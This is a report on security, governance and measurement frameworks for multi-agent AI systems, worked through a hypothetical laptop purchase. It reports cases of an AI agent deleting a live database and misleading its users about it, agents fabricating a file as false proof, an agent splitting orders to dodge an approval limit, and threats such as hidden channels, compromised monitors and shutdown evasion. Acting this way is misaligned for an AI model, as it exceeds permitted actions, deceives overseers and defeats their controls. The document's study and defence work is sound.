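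Indusface, a security company, describes ASI10 as misalignment that develops without an attacker, while Sotiropoulos's definition includes malicious and compromised agents. Companies could therefore classify the same incident differently depending on which summary they rely on.

The Replit case is also limited as evidence about groups. In Sotiropoulos's account, a coding agent invented a maintenance task, deleted a live database and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. The agent acted alone, so the case provides no evidence about collusion.

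Sotiropoulos also rates types of system by the complexity of their risks. Groups of agents inside one company rate "high", and networks of agents from several organisations rate "critical". For both, the priorities include communication, cascades, excess authority and rogue agents. The fifth priority is poisoned memory for groups inside one company and the supply chain for networks across organisations. The laptop buyer has both types of system, since its own three agents work together and one of them deals with a supplier's agent.

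### Threat modelling for groups

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies an earlier OWASP catalogue of threats to systems with several agents. The MAESTRO playbook builds on this guide, and its *Overview* lists common weaknesses of such systems, including poor coordination. Poor coordination can cause a *race condition*, where the result depends on which agent acts first, or a *deadlock*, where each agent is waiting for another. In a deadlock, a payment agent might wait for an invoice while a sales agent waits for payment. These reliability problems can also be security problems, because an attacker who can influence the timing may be able to cause them deliberately.

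Another weakness is that people struggle to trace which agent contributed which step to a decision. The playbook's *Case Studies* apply the method to an expense-claims agent, agents built with the ElizaOS software, and MCP. These case studies are plausible scenarios based on common designs, not actual incidents.

Huang (2025) introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, on the Cloud Security Alliance's website. It is separate from the 2026 study of AI judges with the same name. Huang first compared six older methods. The best known, Microsoft's STRIDE, sorts threats into six categories, such as impersonation and tampering. Huang considers STRIDE a good starting point but objects that it doesn't explicitly cover how AI agents affect one another.

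MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers and lists threats for each. The right-hand column of the table shows what each layer might contain in the laptop purchase.

| Layer | One of Huang's threats | Parts of the laptop purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | A hidden trigger makes the model misbehave | The models that the three agents run on |
| 2. Data operations | Someone changes stored data | The list of approved suppliers |
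| 3. Agent frameworks | A software library contains malicious code | The software that passes assignments between agents |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | An intruder moves from one machine to others | The buyer's cloud servers |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Someone feeds false data into the monitoring system | Test results and message logs |
| 6. Security and compliance | An attacker takes over an AI agent that guards the system | Bank credentials and spending rules |
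| 7. Agent ecosystem | An agent's description exaggerates its abilities | The manager, the bank and the supplier's sales agent |

The security and compliance layer applies to all the others. Threats can cross layers too. In one of Huang's examples, an attacker enters through the infrastructure and plants false data in an agent's data store, which corrupts the next update of the model. A team that assigned each layer to a different specialist could miss this sequence, so MAESTRO has a separate step for threats that cross layers. Teams using MAESTRO then estimate how likely and how harmful each threat is, plan and add safeguards, and keep watching for new threats.

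### A threat model of the laptop purchase

The playbook's *Quickstart* reduces the work to five steps that should take 30 minutes: describe the business context, map the layers, mark the trust boundaries, choose the main threats and pick safeguards.

In the laptop buyer's business context, a mistake could cost up to the price of the order or reveal the $240,000 ceiling. The table above maps the layers. The purchase has at least five *trust boundaries*, which are places where information or instructions pass between parts that shouldn't automatically trust each other. The table below gives one threat at each, with safeguards adapted from Huang's recommendations for common arrangements of agents.

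| Trust boundary | Threat | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Manager and purchasing agent | Someone changes the manager's instructions | Check the input and keep an audit trail |
| Purchasing agent and quote-gathering agent | Someone alters the report of the best price | Secure the channel and have both agents prove their identity |
| Quote-gathering agent and sales agent | A fake agent poses as the supplier | Verify identities and consider the supplier's record |
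| Purchasing agent and payment agent | An attacker who controls the purchasing agent orders a false payment | Restrict what the purchasing agent can order, and monitor it |
| Payment agent and bank | A flood of requests blocks legitimate payments | Limit the rate of requests |

This half-hour of work is useful because it would lead the buyer to protect the channel between the purchasing and quote-gathering agents, which a separate test of either agent might not cover. But a company could adopt all five safeguards and still overspend by $19,200, because no attacker caused that loss.

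A careful team might notice the tax problem when deciding how to check the sales agent's input, because it would have to list what a valid quote contains. The method would help by directing attention to that boundary, but the team would still have to know that suppliers often quote prices before tax, so an experienced buyer might contribute more here than a security engineer.

Threat models also go out of date. Cloud Security Alliance's *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* appeared in April 2025, and A2A has changed a lot since. Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes a tool called TITO that examines an agent's code automatically, so developers can repeat the analysis whenever they change the software. Such a tool would detect that the buyer had changed its payment agent, but it would have no access to the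 supplier's code.

### CoSAI's design advice

CoSAI (2025) published three principles for agentic systems in July 2025. People should govern the systems and be accountable for them; the systems should have firm limits and withstand failures; and their components and actions should be transparent enough to monitor and verify. The principles are broad, but some of the accompanying advice is specific. Like the OpenID Foundation group, CoSAI prefers setting rules in advance to having a person approve every action.

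Developers should also decide beforehand how an agent will fail. It can stop, continue with a limited set of predictable functions, or shut down quickly before it does more damage. The payment agent could stop whenever an invoice differs from the approved total, which would have prevented the overspend. If the quote-gathering agent began behaving strangely, it could keep collecting list prices but stop negotiating.

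CoSAI's *When the Bots Run the Incident Response* (2026) deals more directly with groups of agents. It opens with a 2 a.m. outage, a composite scenario based on how some technically advanced companies already work. One agent investigates the cause, another drafts a code fix, and a third finds the right people to contact. The agents coordinate in a chat channel, and an engineer wakes up to a proposed fix.

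The engineer can read the chat, but that doesn't check the code. A compromised agent may have worked in other channels, and the summary in the main channel may leave that out. CoSAI therefore recommends that agents that write code never install it themselves, and that companies run agents in temporary environments and destroy those environments after each task. It also proposes an "oversight agent" that only monitors other agents and preferably runs on a different model from theirs.

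An agent with little authority can also ask a more powerful one to act for it. The quote-gathering agent might ask the payment agent to send a deposit to hold a price, and the payment agent might comply because the request came from a fellow agent. CoSAI writes that there is no reliable way yet to allow or refuse a request in ordinary language based on the intent behind it. It says that detecting when an agent reveals secrets by summarising many harmless documents is also an unsolved problem.

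CoSAI (2026) lists further publications on MCP security, incident response and how companies should share responsibility for AI systems. A second version of the MCP guidance is in preparation, which is sensible given how much the protocol changed in July.

### Who writes the lists, and on what evidence?

OWASP's list of ten agent risks rests mainly on expert judgement, informed by incidents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the risks "are not theoretical", but their launch post names no incident for four of them, including communication between agents and cascading failures. Some of the named incidents were demonstrations, such as the attack on Auto-GPT by the security company Positive Security. Demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not how often it happens.

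OWASP has made the method behind its separate list for applications built on language models more explicit. According to CyberSaint, the August 2026 edition gives recorded incidents a weight of 25% and a community vote 75%. "Excessive agency", the risk of giving a model too much power to act, rose from sixth place to third. CyberSaint interprets the rise as a sign that losses increasingly come from autonomy, but it could equally reflect what voters worry about, since the vote counts three times as much as the incidents.

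The OWASP launch post, Huang's introduction to MAESTRO and CoSAI's principles contain no data on whether companies that follow their advice have fewer failures. To test whether MAESTRO helps find problems, researchers could give several teams the same group of agents with known faults, have half of the teams use MAESTRO, and compare how many faults each team finds. Researchers would have to follow companies for months after those companies deploy their agents to learn whether the method prevents losses.

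Vendors write much of this material. OWASP's review board has included people from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Oracle, and the chairs of CoSAI's governing board and technical committee come from Google, Cisco, IBM and Anthropic. Companies that sell security products benefit when customers worry about more threats. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* explains how to handle those risks with Microsoft's own Copilot Studio. Companies that sell agents have little reason to advise the laptop buyer to replace three agents with one, though Kim and colleagues' experiments suggest that one sometimes works better.

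Vendors can reply that they also run the systems, and so see failures that outsiders don't. Microsoft (2026) revised its list of agent failures after a year of *red teaming*, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. One addition covers malicious tools and servers that exploit the trust built into MCP. Another covers agents that reveal how they work. A chatbot that leaks its instructions mostly embarrasses its owner, but an agent that reveals when it asks for human approval helps an attacker avoid that check. For example, a supplier who learns the amount above which an agent asks for approval could keep an invoice just below it.

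This reply is persuasive about which threats exist but less persuasive about which matter most, because each vendor sees mainly its own products and customers. OWASP did look beyond vendors. Its review board also had members from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute, and Sotiropoulos lists Airbus, JPMorgan and the British financial regulator among those it consulted.

The same people and organisations contribute to several of the lists, so agreement among the lists is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Huang has worked on OWASP's list for language models, two members of Microsoft's red team reviewed OWASP's agent list, and Microsoft's original taxonomy refers to OWASP's earlier work. OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance have also joined CoSAI's technical committee. This overlap should reduce contradictions between the documents, but it also makes them more likely to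 omit the same threat.

### Failures with no attacker

Alongside its principles, CoSAI notes that it "focuses exclusively on the cybersecurity aspects" of AI. But some of its advice, such as planning how an agent should fail, also helps with accidents.

OWASP's list also covers failures that no attacker causes. ASI08 includes unintentional errors that spread, and ASI10 includes agents that drift without outside interference. The agents in Pitre and colleagues' debates that settled on a wrong answer too early arguably fit ASI08, but looking up the facts helped them more than rate limits and separate networks would have.

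Huang criticises older methods for neglecting collusion and harmful competition between agents, but the threats listed for MAESTRO's seven layers include neither. Most of those threats involve an attacker. Pricing, for example, is listed only as something attackers manipulate.

None of these frameworks covers market failures well. If a buyer's agent always accepts the first offer, no fault has spread from another agent, and the buyer's agent hasn't gone rogue. If several suppliers' agents learn not to undercut one another, each may be doing what its owner wants. The collusion mentioned in ASI10 is among compromised or malicious agents. Working through all ten entries would give a buyer no particular reason to compare its purchase prices with those in a market where people negotiate.

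## Do frameworks written for single models work for systems of agents?

OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and CoSAI wrote their advice with agents in mind. Companies also rely on older AI frameworks, some of which are model-centric, meaning their main unit of testing, documentation or responsibility is a single AI model. Examples include model cards, which describe one model's training and performance, and the policies that AI developers use to decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) accepts that such policies work to an extent for models that increasingly act as agents, but argues that evaluating a model in isolation can't reveal miscoordination, conflict or collusion.

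### Five assumptions

Frameworks written for single models typically assume a fixed product, one responsible developer, a known purpose, testing before release and a clear boundary. These assumptions are reasonable for a model that a company trains once and then sells, but most of them fit the laptop buyer's system poorly.

A test result applies only to the version tested. Suppose the buyer updates each of its three agents monthly, and its 20 suppliers update their sales agents quarterly. The system then changes 116 times a year, about once every three days. The buyer can hold back its own updates until it has tested them, but not its suppliers' updates.

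The system also has no single developer. One company may have trained the model and another sold the agent software, while the buyer connected the parts and wrote the instructions. After the $19,200 overspend, each could show that its part had worked as described.

The assumption of a known purpose holds up better. Buying laptops is a much narrower purpose than a general-purpose model has, so a tester has a clearer idea of what the purchasing system should do. But agents set themselves smaller goals along the way. The quote-gathering agent might open a credit account with a supplier to get a discount, and probably nobody would have tested it for that.

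Testing before release can miss failures that build up over time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. When o3 asked another agent to look the list up, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, which the others took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A short test might have caught the invented list, but not the four-day search that followed.

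Finally, a company can misjudge where its system ends. If a supplier replaces a human salesperson with an agent, the buyer's system gains an agent that the buyer doesn't control, even though the buyer has changed nothing. Reid and colleagues warn that companies may keep treating such a system as entirely their own.

### Two payments for one approval

Even if nothing changes, parts that each meet their requirements can form a system that fails. Suppose the buyer runs two payment agents so that it can still pay suppliers if one breaks down. Each agent may spend up to $150,000 on the laptop order, which has a total budget of $240,000. The purchasing agent approves an invoice for 125 laptops at $1,200 each and posts the approval where both payment agents can read it. Both agents pay the invoice, so the company spends $300,000 even though each agent stayed within its limit.

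Each agent paid an approved supplier the approved amount and stayed within its limit, so a tester who examined either agent alone would have passed it. The bank's check for reused tokens also doesn't help, because each agent has its own token.

The buyer could lower each agent's limit to $120,000, which would keep the total within the budget. But then neither agent could pay the $150,000 invoice, and adding a third agent would raise the possible total to $360,000.

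A shared spending record works better. Before paying, an agent has to reserve the money in the record. The first agent reserves $150,000, which leaves $90,000, and the record refuses the second agent's request. Two details matter here:

- The record has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise both agents could see $240,000 available at the same moment and go ahead.
- The record has to mark each approval as used. If the invoice had been for $100,000, two payments would have come to $200,000, and the budget alone wouldn't have stopped the second one.

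A standard for payment agents could require each agent to respect its limit, and both agents here would conform. The standard would also need to require that the company never pays more than it approved, however many agents can make payments. That requirement applies to the whole system, and only someone who looks at the whole system is likely to write it. Reid and colleagues write more generally that individually safe agents "do not necessarily compose into a safe multi-agent system".

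### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is less focused on single models than its critics sometimes suggest. It applies to AI systems, and its definition of an AI system, adapted partly from ISO/IEC 22989, can likewise cover one of the buyer's agents or all of them together. It also lists interactions with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. *Mind The Gap* (2026) points out that the framework has no separate definition of agentic AI, so agents fall under the general one.

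The framework is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions. For the purchasing system, they might work as follows:

- *Govern* covers policies, responsibilities and an inventory of AI systems. The buyer would put one person in charge of the whole purchase, list both payment agents in the inventory, and plan for failures in suppliers' agents.
- *Map* covers the system's purpose, its setting and the risks of its components, including those from other companies. A diagram of the purchase would show one approval leading to two agents that can both pay.
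- *Measure* covers the choice of tests and metrics, according to the summary in arc42's *NIST AI RMF*. The buyer could give both payment agents the same approval and count the payments.
- *Manage* covers setting priorities, responding to risks and recovering from them. The buyer would add the shared record, and would decide in advance who stops the agents and who asks the supplier for a refund.

A careful company could therefore find the double payment by using the framework, but another could apply all four functions to each agent separately and miss it. NIST allows both approaches, because organisations can choose which parts to apply and the framework sets no pass mark. NIST does warn that the people in charge of one part of an AI system often can't see the other parts. It also advises companies to track emergent risks and consider how to measure them, but lists the lack of agreed metrics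 as an unsolved problem.

NIST can adapt the framework to a technology or sector by publishing a *profile*. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), the 2024 profile for generative AI covers 12 areas of risk and suggests more than 200 actions. The paper attributes proposals for an agentic profile to others, not to NIST. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

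NIST is also revising the framework itself, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, but hasn't announced there what will change. One known request, quoted in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update VCAT March 2026* (2026) from the US government's AI Action Plan, is to remove references to misinformation and diversity, which has little to do with agents.

### What carries over

The parts of a framework that address organisations or whole systems usually work for agents too. ISO/IEC 42001's requirements for an organisation apply whether the buyer uses one model or ten agents. The controls in NIST's SP 800-53 can cover all of the buyer's agents as one system, as with the expense agents.

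| Requirement | What it addresses | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility, audit and correct problems (ISO/IEC 42001) | The organisation | Yes, within one company |
| Restrict access, log events and monitor activity (SP 800-53) | The whole system | Yes, if the boundary includes all the company's agents |
| Review changes before making them (SP 800-53) | The whole system | Partly, because a supplier can change its agent without notice |
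| Test and document a model before release | The model | Only as evidence about one part |

Many of these requirements codify older methods of managing people. Reid and colleagues argue that companies can apply several of these methods to agents, including limited permissions, audit trails and checks on suppliers. They also list differences that weaken the comparison with employees. Agents can spread an error faster than a person can step in, many copies of an agent can share the same flaw, and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter agents.

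Separation of duties, another control in SP 800-53, needs care when applied to systems of agents. A company may forbid the employee who requests a payment from approving it, because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake or agree to commit the same fraud. Two agents that run on the same model can satisfy this rule and still both accept the same false invoice.

### Singapore's framework

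Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced the first version of a framework for agents on January 22, 2026. It extends a general AI framework from 2020. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls the new framework the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. Following it is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

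IMDA published the current version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on May 20, after more than 60 companies had commented on the first. Its four parts cover limiting risks beforehand, making people accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. The May version added a discussion of multi-agent risks. One is *agent sprawl*, in which a company loses track of the agents it has deployed. Another is conflict between agents, for example when a customer service agent offers refunds that a revenue protection agent then blocks.

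Three recommendations matter most for groups of agents. Companies should test agents individually and together, including how compromising one affects the others. Agents should exchange structured messages instead of free text. Companies should also decide in advance which events trigger a review, such as a model update, a new tool, unusual behaviour or a change in the business. Minor changes get a light review, while major ones may require a new risk assessment.

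These recommendations relax two of the five assumptions, because they treat the system as changeable and call for testing to continue after release. They help less with the assumption that the system has a clear boundary. IMDA acknowledges that outcomes become harder to test and predict when agents deal with another organisation's systems, particularly if the company can't inspect those systems. A supplier's new sales agent would lead to a review only if the buyer noticed it.

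The framework also recommends limiting the memory that agents share. The shared spending record is still compatible with this recommendation if agents can use it only to reserve amounts, not to leave one another messages.

One of the framework's case studies comes close to solving the double payment problem. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the combined bank transfer of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware then checks every action and blocks anything outside the authorisation. Because the ceiling applies to the total, it could also limit the combined payments of several agents if every payment went through the same check. But the case study describes only one agent and gives no figures on how often the hardware has blocked a mistaken payment.

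### Berkeley's profile

In February 2026, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley published a profile that extends NIST's framework to agents. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile describes model-centric approaches as largely applicable to agents but possibly insufficient. They may miss features such as tool access, communication between agents and differences in infrastructure.

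The profile's main addition for groups of agents is a baseline for testing. It recommends comparing a group's performance with that of individual agents working on separate parts of the same task. Suppose each of the buyer's three agents does its part correctly 98% of the time. If their errors are independent, about 94% of purchases should succeed. A success rate of only 85% suggests that something is going wrong between the agents. The profile also recommends testing under difficult conditions, such as a partial system failure or a tight deadline. The double payment might appear in such a test, for example if the first agent's confirmation arrived late.

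Companies are also advised to limit what agents can share with one another, so that the agents can't set up hidden channels, and to avoid rewarding agents only for beating their peers, because such agents may learn to sabotage each other.

The profile also grades autonomy from L0, where a person is in direct control, to L5, where people only observe. These grades are easier to apply to one agent than to several. If the purchasing agent needs another agent's approval for large orders, each agent has a supervisor, but no person supervises the pair.

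Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) argues that the profile repeats the design of the model-centric frameworks it criticises. For example, the profile recommends fixed permissions even though it recognises that an agent's scope can grow or shrink as it works. This objection is only partly convincing, because the buyer can still cap its agent's spending even if it doesn't know in advance which suppliers the agent will contact.

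The criticism of shutdown is stronger. According to Stanford Law School, the profile treats shutdown as if only one agent had to be stopped, but stopping an agent doesn't stop others it has already given work to. If the buyer shuts down the purchasing agent, the quote-gathering agent may keep negotiating. Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator pass a shutdown signal to its sub-agents and that each agent have a time limit in case the signal never arrives, although neither measure would bring back laptops the supplier has already shipped.

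### What safety engineers already know

Engineers who design aircraft and chemical plants have long dealt with accidents in which every part worked as specified. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a method for finding such accidents before they happen. Its four steps suit the payment example well:

1. Define the losses to prevent, such as paying more than the company approved.
2. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back. Here the manager instructs the purchasing agent, which instructs two payment agents, which instruct the bank.
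3. For each command, ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command, such as a late confirmation.

The third step has four standard questions, which the table applies to the command "pay the supplier".

| How could the command be unsafe? | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| An agent doesn't give it when needed | Each payment agent assumes that the other has paid | Assign every approval to one agent until it reports back |
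| An agent gives it when it causes harm | The second agent pays an invoice that the first has paid | Mark the approval as used before paying |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | An agent pays after the manager has cancelled the order | Check the approval again immediately before paying |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Authority to pay continues after the purchase is complete | End the authority when the order closes |

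Three of the four requirements come from asking how the agents, the manager and the bank affect one another, and none of them depends on an agent being defective. STPA would also help the buyer notice that the second payment agent, which the buyer had added to guard against breakdowns, created a new way to lose money.

STPA's drawback is the time it takes to carry out and maintain, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which also reports that language models can complete some of the tasks with high accuracy. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted safety tool whose controllers include a language model, a validator, a voting system and an engineer. The analysis found hazards such as unlogged model calls and reports released with unresolved errors. STPA can therefore produce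 useful requirements for systems that contain language models, although this tool had a known set of controllers and didn't add new ones while running.

A second lesson comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems. It requires engineers to consider *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several parts that are supposed to back each other up, much as a shared weakness can make several agents miss the same overcharge. Engineers often represent this with a number called beta (β), the share of a part's failures that also affect its backup. If each of two checks fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is roughly:

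((1 − β) × p)² + β × p

Even a small β makes it much more likely that both checks fail together. If each check on an invoice fails 1% of the time and β is 10%, both checks fail on about one invoice in 925, compared with one in 10,000 if β is zero.

IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating β from features such as physical separation and differences in design. A version for agents would have to cover shared models, training data and instructions. Buying models from two vendors may not make their failures independent. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that both answered incorrectly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This figure isn't an estimate of β, because it counts only cases in which both models were wrong.

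### Where the comparison with machines breaks down

STPA starts from a list of commands, and an agent that can write code or find new tools may do things that aren't on the list. Unlike a mechanical part such as a valve, it may also work around a safeguard. The Gradient Institute's inventory agent, for example, split its orders to stay below the $10,000 approval limit.

Failure rates are less stable too. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor fails from years of records on similar sensors, but a new instruction or model update can change an agent's error rate overnight. An attacker can also change β. Two checking agents may usually make different mistakes, but both will fail together if a supplier finds a sentence that fools them both. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which predates large language models, advises against using AI to correct faults at the three highest of its four safety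 levels.

The methods can still be useful. STPA already covers people, who also improvise. Engineers concentrate on the points where a pilot's decision can cause harm, without needing to predict every thought the pilot might have. Similarly, the buyer can list every way that money leaves its bank account and put a check on each one, even though it can't list every plan its purchasing agent might make.

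This approach works less well when ordinary messages can cause the harm. The quote-gathering agent needs to write freely to suppliers. The buyer can withhold the $240,000 ceiling from it, but the agent can't negotiate without some information that would be useful to a seller.

A larger problem is that STPA needs someone with the authority to impose its requirements. An airline can change its own procedures after an analysis. The laptop buyer could analyse the whole laptop market but has no control over competing suppliers' sales agents.

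### Extend the frameworks or write new ones?

Those who want to extend existing frameworks can argue that the gap is small. The double payment needed one additional requirement, which NIST could put in a profile. Companies already have staff and auditors who know the current frameworks, and separate rules for agents might duplicate or contradict those frameworks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that an agent version of NIST's framework align with and extend established risk standards, for example by assessing an agent's sequence of steps as well as its final output. The Singapore and Berkeley documents both extend existing frameworks and add testing of agents as a group.

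Current use of agents also supports this position. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that systems designed around several coordinating agents were still rare outside coding. In many customer-facing systems, only one agent was active at a time, and it passed the full context to the next. IMDA considers it an open question how far multi-agent systems introduce different kinds of risk. A framework written now could easily focus on the wrong problems.

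The case for new frameworks is that ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework both assume an organisation that manages its own risks, and adding requirements wouldn't change that. Fifty buyers' agents could rush to the same supplier and cause a shortage even if every buyer followed an extended framework perfectly. In aviation, regulators certify each aircraft, while air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart under rules that every pilot has to follow. On this view, agents from different companies need something similar to air traffic control, such as shared records, common rules for a marketplace and an operator who can suspend an agent.

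Reid and colleagues offer a useful way to decide between the two positions by distinguishing systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments where no one is in charge. The first kind needs an extension of existing frameworks more than a new one, as long as the extension includes requirements for the whole system and the company tests the system as a whole. The case for a new framework is much stronger for the other two, because no single company can implement many of the necessary controls.

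Even there, existing frameworks remain useful for each company's own part. A marketplace might require every participant to have a certified management system and keep a log of its agents' actions. The marketplace would still need its own rules on, for example, how long a buyer must wait for offers before choosing one.

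## What can be measured in a standard way today?

The Singapore and Berkeley frameworks both recommend testing agents as a group. A standard can require such a test only if two laboratories that test the same group can expect roughly the same result. To be fit for a standard, a metric should meet five conditions:

- *A defined quantity.* "The share of test purchases in which the company pays no more than it approved" is a quantity. "Good coordination" isn't one until someone decides how to count it.
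- *A fixed procedure.* For agents, this has to cover the tasks, tools, instructions, model versions and number of attempts, as well as the behaviour of any simulated supplier.
- *Repeatable and reproducible results.* ISO 5725, ISO's standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, separates the two. Results are repeatable if one laboratory gets close agreement when it repeats a test with the same equipment, and reproducible if other laboratories with their own equipment agree too.
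- *Stated uncertainty.* The tester has to state how far chance could have moved the result.
- *Evidence that the result predicts behaviour in use.* A purchasing agent that does well with simulated suppliers should also do well with real ones.

An assay of gold jewellery meets all five. The best measures of a single agent can meet the first four if testers are careful, but there is little evidence on whether they meet the fifth.

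### Nine successes in ten

Suppose the buyer's purchasing agent attempts the same test purchase ten times and gets it right nine times, a success rate of 90%. A company that plans to leave the agent unsupervised would also want to know how often it gets several purchases in a row right.

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts. With *c* successes in *n* attempts, the estimate is:

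C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten purchases, and 84 of them leave out the failed one, so the estimate of pass^3 is 84/120, or 70%.

An older, similarly named measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Here pass@3 is 100%, because any three of the ten purchases include at least two successes. This measure suits a programmer who can try three versions of some code and keep the one that works, but not payments, because a wrong payment leaves the account even if the next one is right. The two measures can differ widely. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 13.7% of attempts at 34 hard planning problems. Over three runs, it solved 32.4% of the problems at least once and 2.9% every time.

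Testers also calculate pass^k in different ways. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks, raises the observed success rate to the power *k*. For the nine successful purchases, this gives 72.9%, compared with 70% from the original formula. This method slightly overestimates pass^k on average, but the original formula gives zero whenever an agent has fewer than *k* successes, which hides differences among weak agents. Either formula is reasonable, but a standard needs to specify which one to use.

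*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes code that greatly inflates scores by applying the pass@k formula to the checks on a single answer, as if each check were a separate attempt. A hypothetical agent that submitted one answer and passed four of its ten checks got a pass@5 of 97.6%. Another, also with one answer, passed two of five checks and got 100%, though both agents had passed 40% of their checks.

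### How much could be luck?

Ten purchases are too few to establish a 90% success rate. The Wilson interval is a common way to calculate the range of true rates that fit a result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The last column of the table shows each interval with its endpoints cubed.

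| Result | 95% interval for the success rate | Matching range for three successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% | 21% to 95% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | 56% to 84% |

After ten purchases, then, the buyer can't tell whether three in a row will usually fail or almost always succeed.

Measuring rare failures takes many more tests. If the company's two payment agents never pay the same invoice twice in 100 tests, the true rate of double payment could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

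These calculations assume independent attempts with the same chance of success. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) examines what happens when attempts share a cause. Suppose a supplier's price list is online nine days in ten, and the agent succeeds whenever the list is online and fails whenever it isn't. Its overall success rate is 90%. The chance that three purchases on the same day all succeed is also 90%, rather than the 72.9% expected if the attempts were independent, and a laboratory that tested on only one day would report either 100% or 0%. The paper suggests treating such gaps as a warning that the attempts aren't independent.

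### More tasks or more attempts?

The uncertainty in a test result depends on what the tester wants to conclude from it. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces AI 800-3, a February 2026 NIST report that separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the exact questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. One model can be reliably better than another on the test without being reliably better on the wider population.

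Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula for the variance of the wider estimate:

(τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N) / M

*M* is the number of tasks, and *N* is the number of attempts at each. ρ is the agent's chance of success on a task, τ² measures how much that chance varies between tasks, and E[ ] means the average over tasks.

Suppose the agent always succeeds on 80% of the kinds of purchase a company makes and succeeds half the time on the other 20%. Then τ² is 0.04 and the average of ρ(1 − ρ) is 0.05. The table shows the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, for three ways to run the test.

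| Test | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 10 attempts each | 100 | 6.7 points |
| 10 tasks, 100 attempts each | 1,000 | 6.4 points |
| 100 tasks, 1 attempt each | 100 | 3.0 points |

Making ten times as many attempts at the same ten tasks barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 100 attempts over more tasks cuts it by more than half. But one attempt per task can't show whether the agent is consistent, so a standard also has to require some repeated attempts.

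The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of what the agent will face. Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. If every test quote includes tax, no number of test purchases will reveal the misunderstanding that cost the laptop buyer $19,200.

Comparing two agents is harder still when their scores are close. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of a 500-task coding test, which found that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of the test and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36, or 18,000 task attempts. Many published differences between models are only a few points.

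### Do the results repeat?

An agent's overall score can stay stable across runs even when many of its individual results change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent using GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, through 32 test cases five times. The overall quality score averaged 67.3 out of 100 across the runs, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The agent passed 15 cases every time and failed one every time, but its results on the other 16 varied. A buyer interested in one particular kind of purchase would learn little from the stable average.

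Newer models can be far more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks. It fully completed 42 of them in every run, two in four of the five runs, and six in none. Its success rate was 87.2% and its pass^5 was 84%, so most of its failures were predictable. With a faster way to send and receive data, it completed 40 tasks in every run. A standard therefore has to specify how the agent is connected.

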